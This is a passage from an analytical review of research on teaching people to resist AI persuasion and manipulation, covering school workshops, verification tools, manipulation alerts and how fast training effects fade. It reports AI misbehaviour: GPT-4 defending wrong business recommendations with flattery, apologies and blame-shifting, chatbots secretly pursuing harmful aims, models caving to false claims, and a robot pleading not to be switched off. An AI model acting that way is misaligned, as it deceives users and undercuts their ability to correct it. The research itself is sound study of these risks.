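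Fan and colleagues see a further sign of discernment in the hotel task, where LLMimic players gave higher ratings for truthfulness and social responsibility. These ratings are weak evidence, because the "truthfulness" question measured whether people felt they had enough information to decide, and the "social responsibility" question measured their attitude to AI persuasion in general. A more informative result is that LLMimic players rated the hotel chatbot as more persuasive than the video group did, yet fewer of them chose its hotel. As in several earlier experiments, people's opinion of the persuader poorly predicted its influence.

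### Lessons about wrong answers

A shorter lesson produced a less encouraging result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen of them spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. The others read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. All the pupils then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half of the solutions were plausible but wrong.

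Pupils who had read the full lesson accepted 49 per cent of the wrong solutions, compared with 56 per cent in the other group. With so few pupils, the 95 per cent interval around this difference runs from about 27 percentage points fewer to 13 more, so the experiment shows very little about whether the lesson helped. There was clearer evidence that the lesson did harm, because pupils who had read it in full rejected 37 per cent of the correct solutions, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

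These figures suggest that the lesson made pupils more suspicious but no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Pupils accepted correct solutions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the lesson, but only about 14 points more often with it. The lesson may have been too general to help pupils find the mistake in a particular solution, since those who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the others did.

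A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, and discussed flawed answers. They also practised predicting whether a question would get a useful reply, trying it, judging the reply and improving the question if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

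The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete suggestions, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. When they used an incomplete suggestion, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other group. They were not significantly more likely to reject good suggestions, unlike the Estonian pupils who rejected more correct solutions. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, about one point higher than the other group's.

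The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because which classes attended depended on the school timetable. The final analysis covered 116 of the 162 pupils who started, and 27 of those who dropped out had attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils keen enough to turn up for both may already have been better at science. The workshop also did not cover sycophancy or checking facts against other sources.

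The obvious difference between the two lessons is practice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that people need to experience AI failures for themselves, not just know about them. The results fit that idea but cannot confirm it, because the two experiments also differed in the pupils' age, lesson length and task.

#### Accepting an answer and yielding to an argument

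These school experiments do not contradict Fan and colleagues' result, because they measured something else. Someone who relies on a wrong answer has failed to catch a mistake, but she may have no opinion about the answer and may only have wanted to save effort. Someone who yields to an argument changes her view or choice because of what the AI argued. Researchers can measure reliance on wrong answers with an answer key. To measure persuasion they need a comparison group, and many political questions have no answer key.

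A pupil can also be good at checking AI answers without being good at resisting persuasion. With enough time, she can check a screenshot of ChatGPT's maths solution line by line, without having to deal with any counterarguments. Asking follow-up questions helped the French pupils because the chatbot's first reply was often incomplete and it wasn't arguing for a position. When a chatbot is arguing for one, each follow-up question gives it another chance to persuade.

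### Teaching how voice assistants persuade

Some lessons cover persuasion more directly. Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, developed two online modules about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Each took about 25 minutes.

The first module explained why people treat machines like people. It opened with a well-known 1944 film of moving geometric shapes that viewers see as having personalities, then covered risks such as trusting an assistant too much or telling it private things. The second taught people to recognise design features that make an assistant seem human, including emotion and personalisation, and offered strategies for resisting them. In one exercise, an assistant recommends a cough medicine, then asks more questions about the user's health. Learners had to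 work out that the answers could help it target advertising and sell other products.

Thirty-six university students took the first module and another 34 took the second, and all of them answered the same questions before and after. Their understanding of how assistants persuade rose from 3.5 to 3.9 out of 5 with the first module and from 3.4 to 4.1 with the second. They also became more aware of assistants' intent to persuade and sell, and trusted assistants less with personal information.

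Students who took the first module became less confident that they could avoid an assistant's influence (3.4 before, 3.0 after). Those who took the second felt better at recognising persuasion but no better at resisting it. Markus and colleagues suggest that the loss of confidence could be a useful "aha" moment, which is plausible because Sagarin and colleagues' advertising lessons worked best after students had seen that an advertisement had fooled them. But those students then had a chance to resist real advertisements, whereas nobody in this study faced a persuasive assistant.

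Markus and colleagues had no group that skipped the training. Students who have just read that voice assistants try to sell things can be expected to say so when asked. The study measured two of the three outcomes that matter here, noticing persuasion and thinking less of the persuader. It did not measure the third, behaviour, as Markus and colleagues acknowledge.

### Suspicion or a way to check

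A company could give people a quick way to check what a chatbot tells them, instead of teaching them to distrust it. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people, who each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It replied with false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The assistant wrote in a chatty style for some people and a less conversational one for others. Some people were given no means of checking the reply, some saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, and others had a button for checking whether evidence supported it. Clicking the button was optional for some of them, while the rest had to click it before continuing.

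McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people found the chatty assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd. Nearly half of those given the choice used the verification button. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. They were also less likely to accept the false claims.

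Some of the difference between people who chose to click and those who did not may have existed beforehand, because sceptical people are more likely to check. The compulsory button avoids this problem, since everyone who got it had to click. But the experiment cannot show whether the tool teaches people to tell true replies from false ones. Every reply was false, so a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. In practice the tool should do more than make people distrustful, because a working version would confirm true replies as well as expose false ones.

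The low take-up is a limitation. More than half of the participants did not use the button, even though it was right beside the reply, the subject was health, and they thought they were testing the product. Telling people to check may not help much. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that prompting users of AI search engines to verify information did not make them more likely to do so. People were more likely to check when they already doubted the information, and less likely when it came with credible sources.

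Whether suspicion helps or harms people could therefore depend on whether they go on to check what the AI tells them. Encouraging distrust can make people perform worse when they have only their own judgement to rely on. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less reliable over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The Estonian pupils were in a similar position, since they could reject ChatGPT's solution but then had to solve the puzzle themselves. An obvious next step would be to combine a lesson with a checking tool, so that people who become suspicious can check the AI's claims.

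Checking also works better against false claims than against selective ones. In the earlier example, where the advocate hides the unfavourable evidence, a verification button would confirm all five facts and might leave the listener more convinced. To help her, the tool would have to search for the evidence the advocate left out.

### The experiment that is still missing

A brief search in December 2026 found no trial that taught people rhetorical techniques, had them talk with an AI arguing for a position, and compared their change in attitude with that of untrained people. Such a trial would be the most direct test of whether spotting tactics protects people. LLMimic taught mainly how models learn, and its experiment measured payments and hotel choices. Bad News and the prebunking videos teach techniques, but researchers tested them on headlines and posts rather than in conversations.

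The closest experiment is *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). Before a live conversation with a chatbot, some of the 150 participants received a briefing on five manipulative behaviours: flattery, favouring a brand, pretending to have human feelings, slipping in content the user had not asked for, and giving harmful guidance. Others got no briefing, but a cartoon dog on the screen alerted them whenever a separate AI system detected one of these behaviours. Each approach had one version that required people to respond to a prompt and another that only asked them to reflect. A fifth group had no help. Participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation, and the researchers recorded how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations.

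People without help followed 71.7 per cent of these recommendations. Neither version of the briefing significantly reduced that rate. Alerts that only asked people to reflect reduced it to 53.7 per cent. With alerts that demanded a response, the rate was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the rate with no help or with the reflection alerts. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect of the briefing and is weak evidence that teaching people in advance fails. It also measured compliance rather than attitudes.

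Participants could flag replies that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent of them never flagged one that was. Flattery was the hardest behaviour to notice. People flagged it 4 per cent of the time and went along with it 77 per cent of the time. The alerts that reduced compliance did not significantly increase flagging or awareness. Some people therefore seem to have resisted without reporting that anything was wrong, which is the reverse of the usual problem, in which people notice an attempt to persuade them and give in anyway. But flagging takes effort, and they may not have bothered.

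A larger experiment supports giving people help during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some used an interface called DISARM, which highlighted manipulative wording in the chatbot's replies, named the tactics and explained the hidden motive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

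This is the best evidence so far that naming tactics can protect people in a live conversation, but DISARM also exposed the chatbot's motive, and the British experiment had already found that a single notice doing that was effective. The chatbot relied on emotional manipulation, so its replies contained tricks to point out, unlike the fact-heavy arguments that have worked best in political experiments. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so it didn't test whether a false alarm would also make people resist good advice.

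In 12 preliminary interviews, Smith and colleagues found that people used short tags on individual messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat. One participant had sensed some pressure from the chatbot but could not say what kind until they read the tags. Someone taught about the tactics beforehand would have to remember the right name while also following the conversation.

Testing whether people can do this would not be expensive. If training halved a 12-point shift, as the warning did in the hypothetical experiment described earlier, an experiment with about 175 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had nearly 500 people in each group. Adding a chatbot that argues for something true would show whether the training had taught people to judge arguments or only to resist them.

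## Observations of an AI defending its answers to professionals

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people. In 2023, employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to work on a business case, and when they questioned its recommendation, it argued for it without having been told to persuade them. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports on the study that documented this, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg, Karim Lakhani and colleagues. The researchers call the behaviour "persuasion bombing" and advise companies to train employees to recognise the tactics. Their study did not test such training, but the larger experiment it came from tested a different kind, with discouraging results.

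### The case and the consultants

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran the larger experiment, which a journal published in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The "frontier" separates tasks that AI does well from tasks that it does badly, though the two can look equally hard to a person.

In the task beyond that boundary, consultants had up to an hour to write a note to the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company, recommending which of its three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. The researchers designed the case to make GPT-4 err. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

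Accounts of the persuasion study differ on its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, reports 244 consultants and 132 attempts at validation (checking or contesting what GPT-4 had written). MIT Sloan also reports 244 consultants, in an article about how they worked with AI on the same case.

These numbers are consistent if 244 consultants had GPT-4 for this case and 72 of them challenged it a total of 132 times. Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned 373 people to the case and gave about two-thirds of them GPT-4, which is close to 244. The prompts probably come from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each. If they came from only the 72, each person would have had to write about 60, or one a minute for the whole hour.

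If this is right, about 70 per cent of the consultants never challenged GPT-4, and the rest did so fewer than twice on average. The researchers describe a defence that escalates in three stages, but if each of the 72 made at least one challenge, at most 30 can have made three or more. The full escalation may therefore come from a minority of the conversations, unless a single challenge often ran over several prompts.

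People may challenge an AI less than they would a colleague. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their view. Some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its position as fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in arguing.

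Ballot and colleagues found the opposite with COVID-19 conspiracy theories, where the same chatbot persuaded people more when they thought it was human. The topics may explain the difference, since few people care much about when others exercise.

### Appeals to credibility, logic and emotion

The consultants challenged GPT-4 by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing with it. Randazzo and colleagues sorted the tactics in its replies into 14 types and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

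- Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, displaying calculations, and shifting the blame ("it seems you did not provide any financial data").
- Appeals to logic included comparisons between the brands, precise-looking figures, and new ways of framing the analysis that supported the same conclusion.
- Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant, copying the consultant's wording, and writing "we" as if the two were partners.

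According to Walsh, GPT-4 responded to an early challenge with more statistics and information to support its answer. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of all three appeals.

The categories overlap. Walsh lists apologies among the appeals to credibility but also describes them as part of the emotional stage. A reply's category also doesn't show whether the reply was misleading. For example, a good analyst shows her calculations when a client questions them.

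The appeals to logic may not be a response to being challenged. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found persuasive strategies in nearly all the everyday conversations they examined with five language models, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. Finding such appeals after a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the AI is defending its answer. Better evidence is that the appeals grew more intense and varied as consultants kept challenging it, while its conclusion stayed the same.

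#### How an exchange might go

This invented exchange follows the stages the researchers describe. GPT-4 recommends the men's brand because its sales have grown fastest, and a consultant asks it to check the growth figure. GPT-4 repeats the figure and adds a table of profit margins and a summary of menswear trends, neither of which she asked for.

She then points out an inconsistency. A manager says in one of the interviews that most of the growth came from a single large order. GPT-4 apologises and says that she is right and that it has now taken the order into account, but it still recommends the men's brand. When she says she would choose the women's brand, it praises her caution, lists five more strengths of the men's brand and suggests how "we" could present the plan to the chief executive.

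She now has much more to read but still doesn't know how fast the men's brand would have grown without that order. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that so much unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

As with other fact-heavy arguments, knowing the names of the tactics would not help the professional judge how much weight to give the table of margins. She would do better to ask whether the reply had answered her objection, which requires no knowledge of rhetoric.

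### Was GPT-4 just doing what it was asked?

Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that a language model told to validate its answer responds as a person would, as its developers designed it to. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor's judgment. He doubts that the case has a single correct answer and points out that the model dates from 2023.

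The objection is reasonable for some of the prompts. Walsh says many exchanges involved requests for clarification or justification, and someone who asks why GPT-4 chose the men's brand has asked for an argument for that choice. The objection is less convincing when the consultant asked GPT-4 to check a figure or showed that two of its statements conflicted. She wanted to know whether the answer was wrong, and more reasons to believe it did not help her find out.

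An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, because some of the consultants' objections were probably mistaken. To tell whether GPT-4 should have changed its answers, researchers would need to separate the sound objections from the unsound ones and count how often it changed its recommendation after each kind. Skills4Good AI says that all 132 attempts to challenge GPT-4 led to escalation. If so, GPT-4 responded to sound and unsound objections in much the same way, which would be a more serious failing than arguing too much.

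Downes's doubt about the correct answer is easier to settle. One reason to trust the answer key is that most consultants without AI reached the same answer. The graders agreed in over 95 per cent of cases on whether a recommendation was correct, but this is weaker evidence because it shows only that they could apply the key.

### Training that did not help

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write effective prompts.

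| How consultants worked | Recommended the correct brand |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70% |
| With GPT-4 after the overview | 60% |

Consultants using GPT-4 were therefore about 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those working without it. But on work that suited GPT-4, consultants in the same project who used it finished 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced results of 40 per cent higher quality, according to One Useful Thing, the newsletter of the researchers' colleague Ethan Mollick.

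The firm's own report on the experiment (BCG Henderson Institute, 2023) explains that the overview also covered the technology's limits. It suggests that the training may have made people overconfident about using GPT-4, which is plausible but untested. People who had just learned to write better prompts may also simply have used GPT-4 more, on a task where using it was a mistake.

The harm from the overview is less certain than the harm from GPT-4. If about half of the 244 consultants with GPT-4 got the overview, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 10-point gap between those with and without it runs from about 22 points worse with the overview to 2 points better. The overview may have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

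The overview taught people to get more out of GPT-4 and mentioned that the model could be wrong. It did not cover persuasion tactics, so its results don't show that teaching people about those tactics fails. The French pupils' workshop, which included practice with flawed answers, had better results.

### What the rhetoric itself contributed

The persuasion study cannot show how much GPT-4's rhetoric changed the consultants' minds. Randazzo told Walsh that the user "is persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Either is possible, and each calls for a different remedy. But a consultant could also have accepted the wrong brand because the first reply looked reasonable and she had less than an hour. In that case, the fall from 84.5 per cent would have happened even if GPT-4 had not defended its answers.

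The consultants who challenged GPT-4 chose to do so. They may have been more expert or more confused than the others, or may have received an unusually bad first answer. Comparing their final recommendations with those of the consultants who raised no objection would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of GPT-4's rhetoric.

A fairer test would have GPT-4 defend the same wrong answer to everyone who challenged it. Each person would be randomly assigned to receive a plain restatement, additional data, or apologies and flattery. Half of each group could read a warning about these tactics beforehand. This would show which appeals work and whether the warning weakens them.

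*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that randomised whether a robot argued on its own behalf. In it, 85 people worked with Nao, a small humanoid robot that behaved either sociably or like a machine. Afterwards, the experimenter told each person over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

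Of the 43 people who heard the robot plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on. People were more likely to leave the robot on when it objected than when it stayed silent. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine before pleading with them. The researchers suggest that this was because the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

Random assignment shows that the objection caused the difference, and the researchers measured an action instead of an opinion. But people lost nothing by leaving the robot on. Some said they did so because they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, so they were being considerate more than changing their minds about a fact. A consultant who recommends the wrong brand, by contrast, has made a mistake that she would want to correct.

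### Newer models and the opposite failure

Newer models can still defend a wrong answer. In November 2025, more than two years after the consultants' experiment, Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of faking his evidence. But newer models can also abandon a correct answer. In September 2026, the University of Arizona reported that, in tests of seven models, generative AI gave in to pressure and argument from misinformed users. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), apparently describing the same study, explains that an answer that looks reliable in a single exchange can become unstable once the user repeats a false claim.

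A model that resists challenges and one that yields to them fail in the same way when a user wants to check an answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a user who challenges the model is right half the time. The table shows three hypothetical models.

| | Changes its answer when the user is right | Changes its answer when the user is wrong | Chance the user is right if it changes its answer | Chance the user is right if it does not |
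|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| Yielding model | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Discerning model | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The stubborn model nearly always keeps its answer, so the user is about as likely to be right as before she asked. The yielding model nearly always agrees with her, so she learns almost nothing from it either. Only the discerning model's response gives her a good reason to change her mind or keep it.

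This makes it hard to write a warning or a lesson. People who have learned that AI defends its mistakes may keep pushing until the model changes its answer, then take the change as proof that they were right. If the model yields easily and its original answer was correct, they would have done better to accept it. Those who have learned that AI flatters its users may ignore a correction they needed. Users would have to know which way a particular model tends to err, and the same model can err in both directions, as Gemini 3 did.

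### Checking outside the conversation

Walsh reports that the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat as well as learning to recognise the tactics. Skills4Good AI argues that recognising the tactics during a conversation doesn't stop them from persuading, so people have to leave the conversation to check. It sells a method for doing this, and the consultant study did not compare outside checking with recognising the tactics. Its argument still makes sense for professionals who have a source to consult, such as the interviews in the Kleding case, which stay the same however many arguments GPT-4 produces.

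The researchers also suggest "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, similarly advise companies to check important answers in a new session, with a second model or another reviewer. In a new session, the AI has no earlier answer to defend, and the reviewer is not exposed to the apologies and flattery that built up in the first session.

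But a second model can make the same mistake as the first. If both rely on the Kleding spreadsheet and overlook the interviews, they will agree on the wrong brand, and the consultant may be more confident than if she had asked only one. She would learn more by asking the second model for the strongest evidence in the interviews against the recommendation than by asking whether it agrees.

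## Follow-up studies of how long resistance lasts

Most of the experiments described so far measured resistance within minutes of the training or warning, so they can't show whether a course on AI persuasion in January would still help a consultant when a chatbot defends a bad recommendation in March. Studies that followed people for longer suggest much of the effect disappears within weeks unless people practise what they learned.

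### How fast training fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans. For the training, one experiment used a text about climate misinformation, one the Bad News game, and three a short video about emotional language. The researchers tested people straight afterwards, about ten days later (typically eight or nine) or about thirty days later (typically 29).

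The table shows how much better trained people did than untrained people, in standard deviations (d). The video figures come from the last and most complete of the three video experiments.

| Training | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 |

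The three experiments measured different things, so the rows are better for comparing how fast each effect faded than how large it was.

In the text experiment, people estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. The correct answer is 97%. They then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated again. Untrained people's average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5%. People who had just read the training text raised theirs from 84.7% to 92.1%, despite the petition.

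About half of the training text's effect remained after eight days and 38 per cent after 29. The effect faded more slowly over time, with a half-life of about eight days at first and about 47 days later. These rates are rough because the 95 per cent interval for the effect at 29 days runs from 0.09 to 0.47. The text also described the scientific consensus, so some of what lasted may have been memory of a fact rather than resistance to an argument.

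The game's effect faded faster. Dropouts left about 135 people in each group instead of the planned 220, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting benefit. Its results also cover only ratings of misleading posts, so they can't show whether players became worse at telling misleading posts from others or just less suspicious of posts in general.

The video experiment had a better measure because it compared people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts about the same news stories. The video kept 78 per cent of its effect for a month and seems the most durable of the three, but those participants had also practised, which may have helped the effect last.

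These results do not fit McGuire's prediction that protection against new arguments would grow for a while before declining, as people thought of more arguments of their own. Maertens and colleagues note that Banas and Rains had already found only limited evidence for such a delay in their 2010 meta-analysis, and cite the same paper for the suggestion that a decline may be detectable after two weeks. The text experiment by Maertens and colleagues did not directly test McGuire's idea, because people faced the same misinformation that the training had refuted. The game and video experiments used new posts, and the effects still shrank.

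### A test is also practice

Everyone in the month-long video experiment rated one set of posts right after watching and another 29 days later. The first rating let them practise what they had just learned. An earlier video experiment avoided this by testing different people at each point. Maertens and colleagues report that, without a booster, the video's effect in that experiment was no longer significant within two weeks.

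Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested the effect of practice. In their first study, with 503 people, some participants judged social media posts straight after watching a training video, and others did not. Two days later, those who had taken the immediate test were still better than untrained people at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but those who had only watched the video were not (d = 0.01). A second study, with 673 people and a game instead of a video, produced a very similar result, as well as evidence that the immediate test helped people remember the lesson.

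Fazio, Hong and Pillai, in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, found that recalling the content of fact-checking articles reduced how much people forgot over the following week. Students benefit in the same way when they try to answer questions about a textbook chapter from memory instead of rereading it.

A follow-up study that also quizzes people at the start measures the effect of training plus a quiz. Someone who sees a prebunking video as an advertisement usually gets no quiz, so the effect may be gone in days. This is another reason to doubt the Instagram study, where the gap between viewers and non-viewers was no smaller after five months. The effect of such a short video probably fades at least a little in that time.

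The finding is useful to course designers because a short exercise takes little time. Leder and colleagues included this kind of practice in their feedback exercises, which still helped players of Bad News a week later.

### What boosters restored

Maertens and colleagues gave some participants a booster eight or nine days after the training. In the text experiment, the booster was a second reading of the same text. On day 29, the effect was 0.48 for people who had read it twice and 0.28 for those who had read it once. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it could come from timing, since the boosted group had last read the text three weeks earlier instead of four.

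The booster for Bad News was a five-minute version in which players chose three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. It improved their memory of the original game but did not significantly improve their ratings of misleading posts.

The last video experiment compared three boosters. The first repeated the original video. The second used emotional music and warned about manipulative content without explaining how it works. The third explained the technique again but left out the warning and the music. The table shows each group's results on day 29, with memory measured by a 12-question test on the original video.

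| Second video | Discernment compared with untrained people (d) | Extra correct answers on the memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 | – |
| Warning only | 0.26 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The explanation-only video was the only booster that clearly improved discernment. Discernment was about 0.21 higher with it than with no booster. I calculated a margin of error of roughly 0.14 from the published figures.

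#### Is memory the reason?

Maertens and colleagues conclude that resistance lasts mainly because people remember the lesson. Across all three formats, people who remembered more of the training resisted misinformation better. Boosters improved memory without making people feel more motivated to defend themselves. In their model, motivation matters mostly because it helps people remember.

This is plausible, but the table shows that watching the original video again improved memory the most, yet left discernment almost the same as with no booster. Remembering the video may not be enough. The memory test included questions such as which example the video had used, and someone can recall an example without recognising the same technique in a new post.

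The link between memory and resistance is also a correlation. People who pay close attention to surveys will probably remember more of a video and judge posts more carefully, even if neither causes the other.

The warning-only booster did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so it provides little evidence about whether motivation prolongs resistance. To test that, researchers would first need a booster that raises motivation.

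About 60 per cent of the people in the last video experiment were missing from the final analysis, which adds some uncertainty. The groups lost similar proportions, so comparing them is reasonable. But people who complete three surveys in a month are probably more conscientious than average, and the lesson's effect may fade faster for everyone else.

### When an AI does the teaching

Two studies followed people for weeks after an AI had tried to teach them to resist false claims. In both, the misinformation came from a source other than the AI.

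For *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote material refuting rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. About nine in ten participants talked with a chatbot and the rest read an article. A control group received AI material on other election topics. Everyone then read real articles promoting the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

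Agreement was 0.32 points lower with the prebunking than without it. When 4,385 people answered again after the election, the difference was 0.20 points (95 per cent interval about 0.05 to 0.35), a little over 60 per cent of the original. Linegar and colleagues describe the gap between surveys as about a week, but based on the survey dates it could have been anywhere from 7 to 22 days.

The prebunking also reduced belief in rumours about the topic participants had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Linegar and colleagues take this as a sign of broader resistance, but all the rumours were false, so participants may instead have become more doubtful of any claim of election fraud.

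The effect of prebunking on trust in the national election did not clearly last. It was 0.16 points at first and 0.08 at the follow-up, and the later figure was not statistically significant. By then people knew who had won, and Republicans' confidence had risen by much more than prebunking could explain.

This study is good evidence that a difference in belief can last beyond a single session, but weaker evidence that resistance lasts, because people read the rumours immediately after the prebunking. To test whether resistance lasts, the researchers would have had to wait a week before showing people the rumours.

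In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked whether people learn to judge news by discussing it with an AI. Their 67 participants attended sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session they judged four headlines with images, half of them fake, then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

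The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed, but people showed no sign of learning to judge items without it. Between week 0 and week 4, their accuracy at the start of a session fell by 6.8 points, though this could be due to chance (interval from a 15.3-point drop to a 1.7-point rise). Their accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points over the same period, mostly because they missed more fakes.

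Rani and colleagues suggest that AI help may erode people's ability. I think that goes too far, because nobody did the same tasks without AI. People may instead have become bored or tired by the third 40-minute session. The partial recovery between sessions also fits tiredness or short-term reliance better than a lasting loss of skill.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. The group as a whole had not improved, yet the researchers classed 18 of the 67 as having started out sceptical and come to trust the chatbot's help. One of these 18 complained in week 0 that the chatbot had not taught him anything, then said in week 4 that it had taught him to check several sources.

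Some ways of teaching may work better than others. People tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). This fits the findings about practice, but the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so a few such correlations could appear by chance.

### How long do warnings about AI last?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and separately Orchinik and Rand, measured people's opinions straight after one conversation. Neither team contacted people again or showed anyone the same warning in a second conversation, so their results don't show whether any resistance lasts or how the same warning affects people the second time they see it.

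The first question is whether warned people still differ from unwarned people a month later. In the British study, disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced the shift in people's views by about 6.8 points. If both groups kept about 40 per cent of their shift after a month, roughly as people did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the difference would shrink to 2.7 points. It could shrink further if people remembered the chatbot's facts but forgot the notice about its intent.

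The second question is whether a warning still protects people in a later conversation that has no warning. Orchinik and Rand's paragraph might, because it teaches something general about language models, but their participants only had to remember it for one chat. The French school workshop described earlier came closer to testing this, since pupils used the chatbot two days later, but that chatbot was not trying to persuade them.

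### Fading protection against repeated persuasion

Later conversations can weaken the effect of a single lesson. Craig and Vijaykumar found in *One Dose Is Not Enough* that World Health Organization infographics correcting COVID-19 myths were less effective if people saw misinformation afterwards.

A simple model shows how quickly a lesson could lose this contest. Assume that training halves persuasion at first and that this protection itself halves every 30 days:

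protection after *t* days = 50% × (1/2)^(*t*/30)

Assuming protection halves every 30 days, it is down to about 6 per cent after 90 days. Over 29 days, the effect of Maertens and colleagues' text halved about every 21 days. The effect of their video halved about every 81 days, though the immediate test helped it last. Those experiments used posts and a petition, so protection could fade at a different rate against a chatbot.

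Suppose the user has one persuasive conversation on the day of the training and another every 30 days. Each conversation would move an untrained person 10 points in the same direction. People keep 40 per cent of their shift from one month to the next, and new shifts add to what is left.

| Day | Protection left | Total shift, trained once | Total shift, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
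| 30 | 25% | 9.5 points | 14.0 points |
| 60 | 12.5% | 12.6 points | 15.6 points |
| 90 | 6.25% | 14.4 points | 16.2 points |

By day 90, the training prevents less than 2 points of movement. If a booster restored the full 50 per cent before every conversation, the trained person would have moved about 8 points instead of 14. Real boosters may restore less, and people may become harder to move when they hear the same case again. Even so, the calculation shows why an experiment with one conversation can overstate how useful a single lesson would be to someone who talks with a chatbot all year.

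### A notice that nobody has to remember

A notice inside the chat window avoids the problem of forgetting, because it is there whenever the chatbot is. But people respond less to a notice the more often they see it (habituation).

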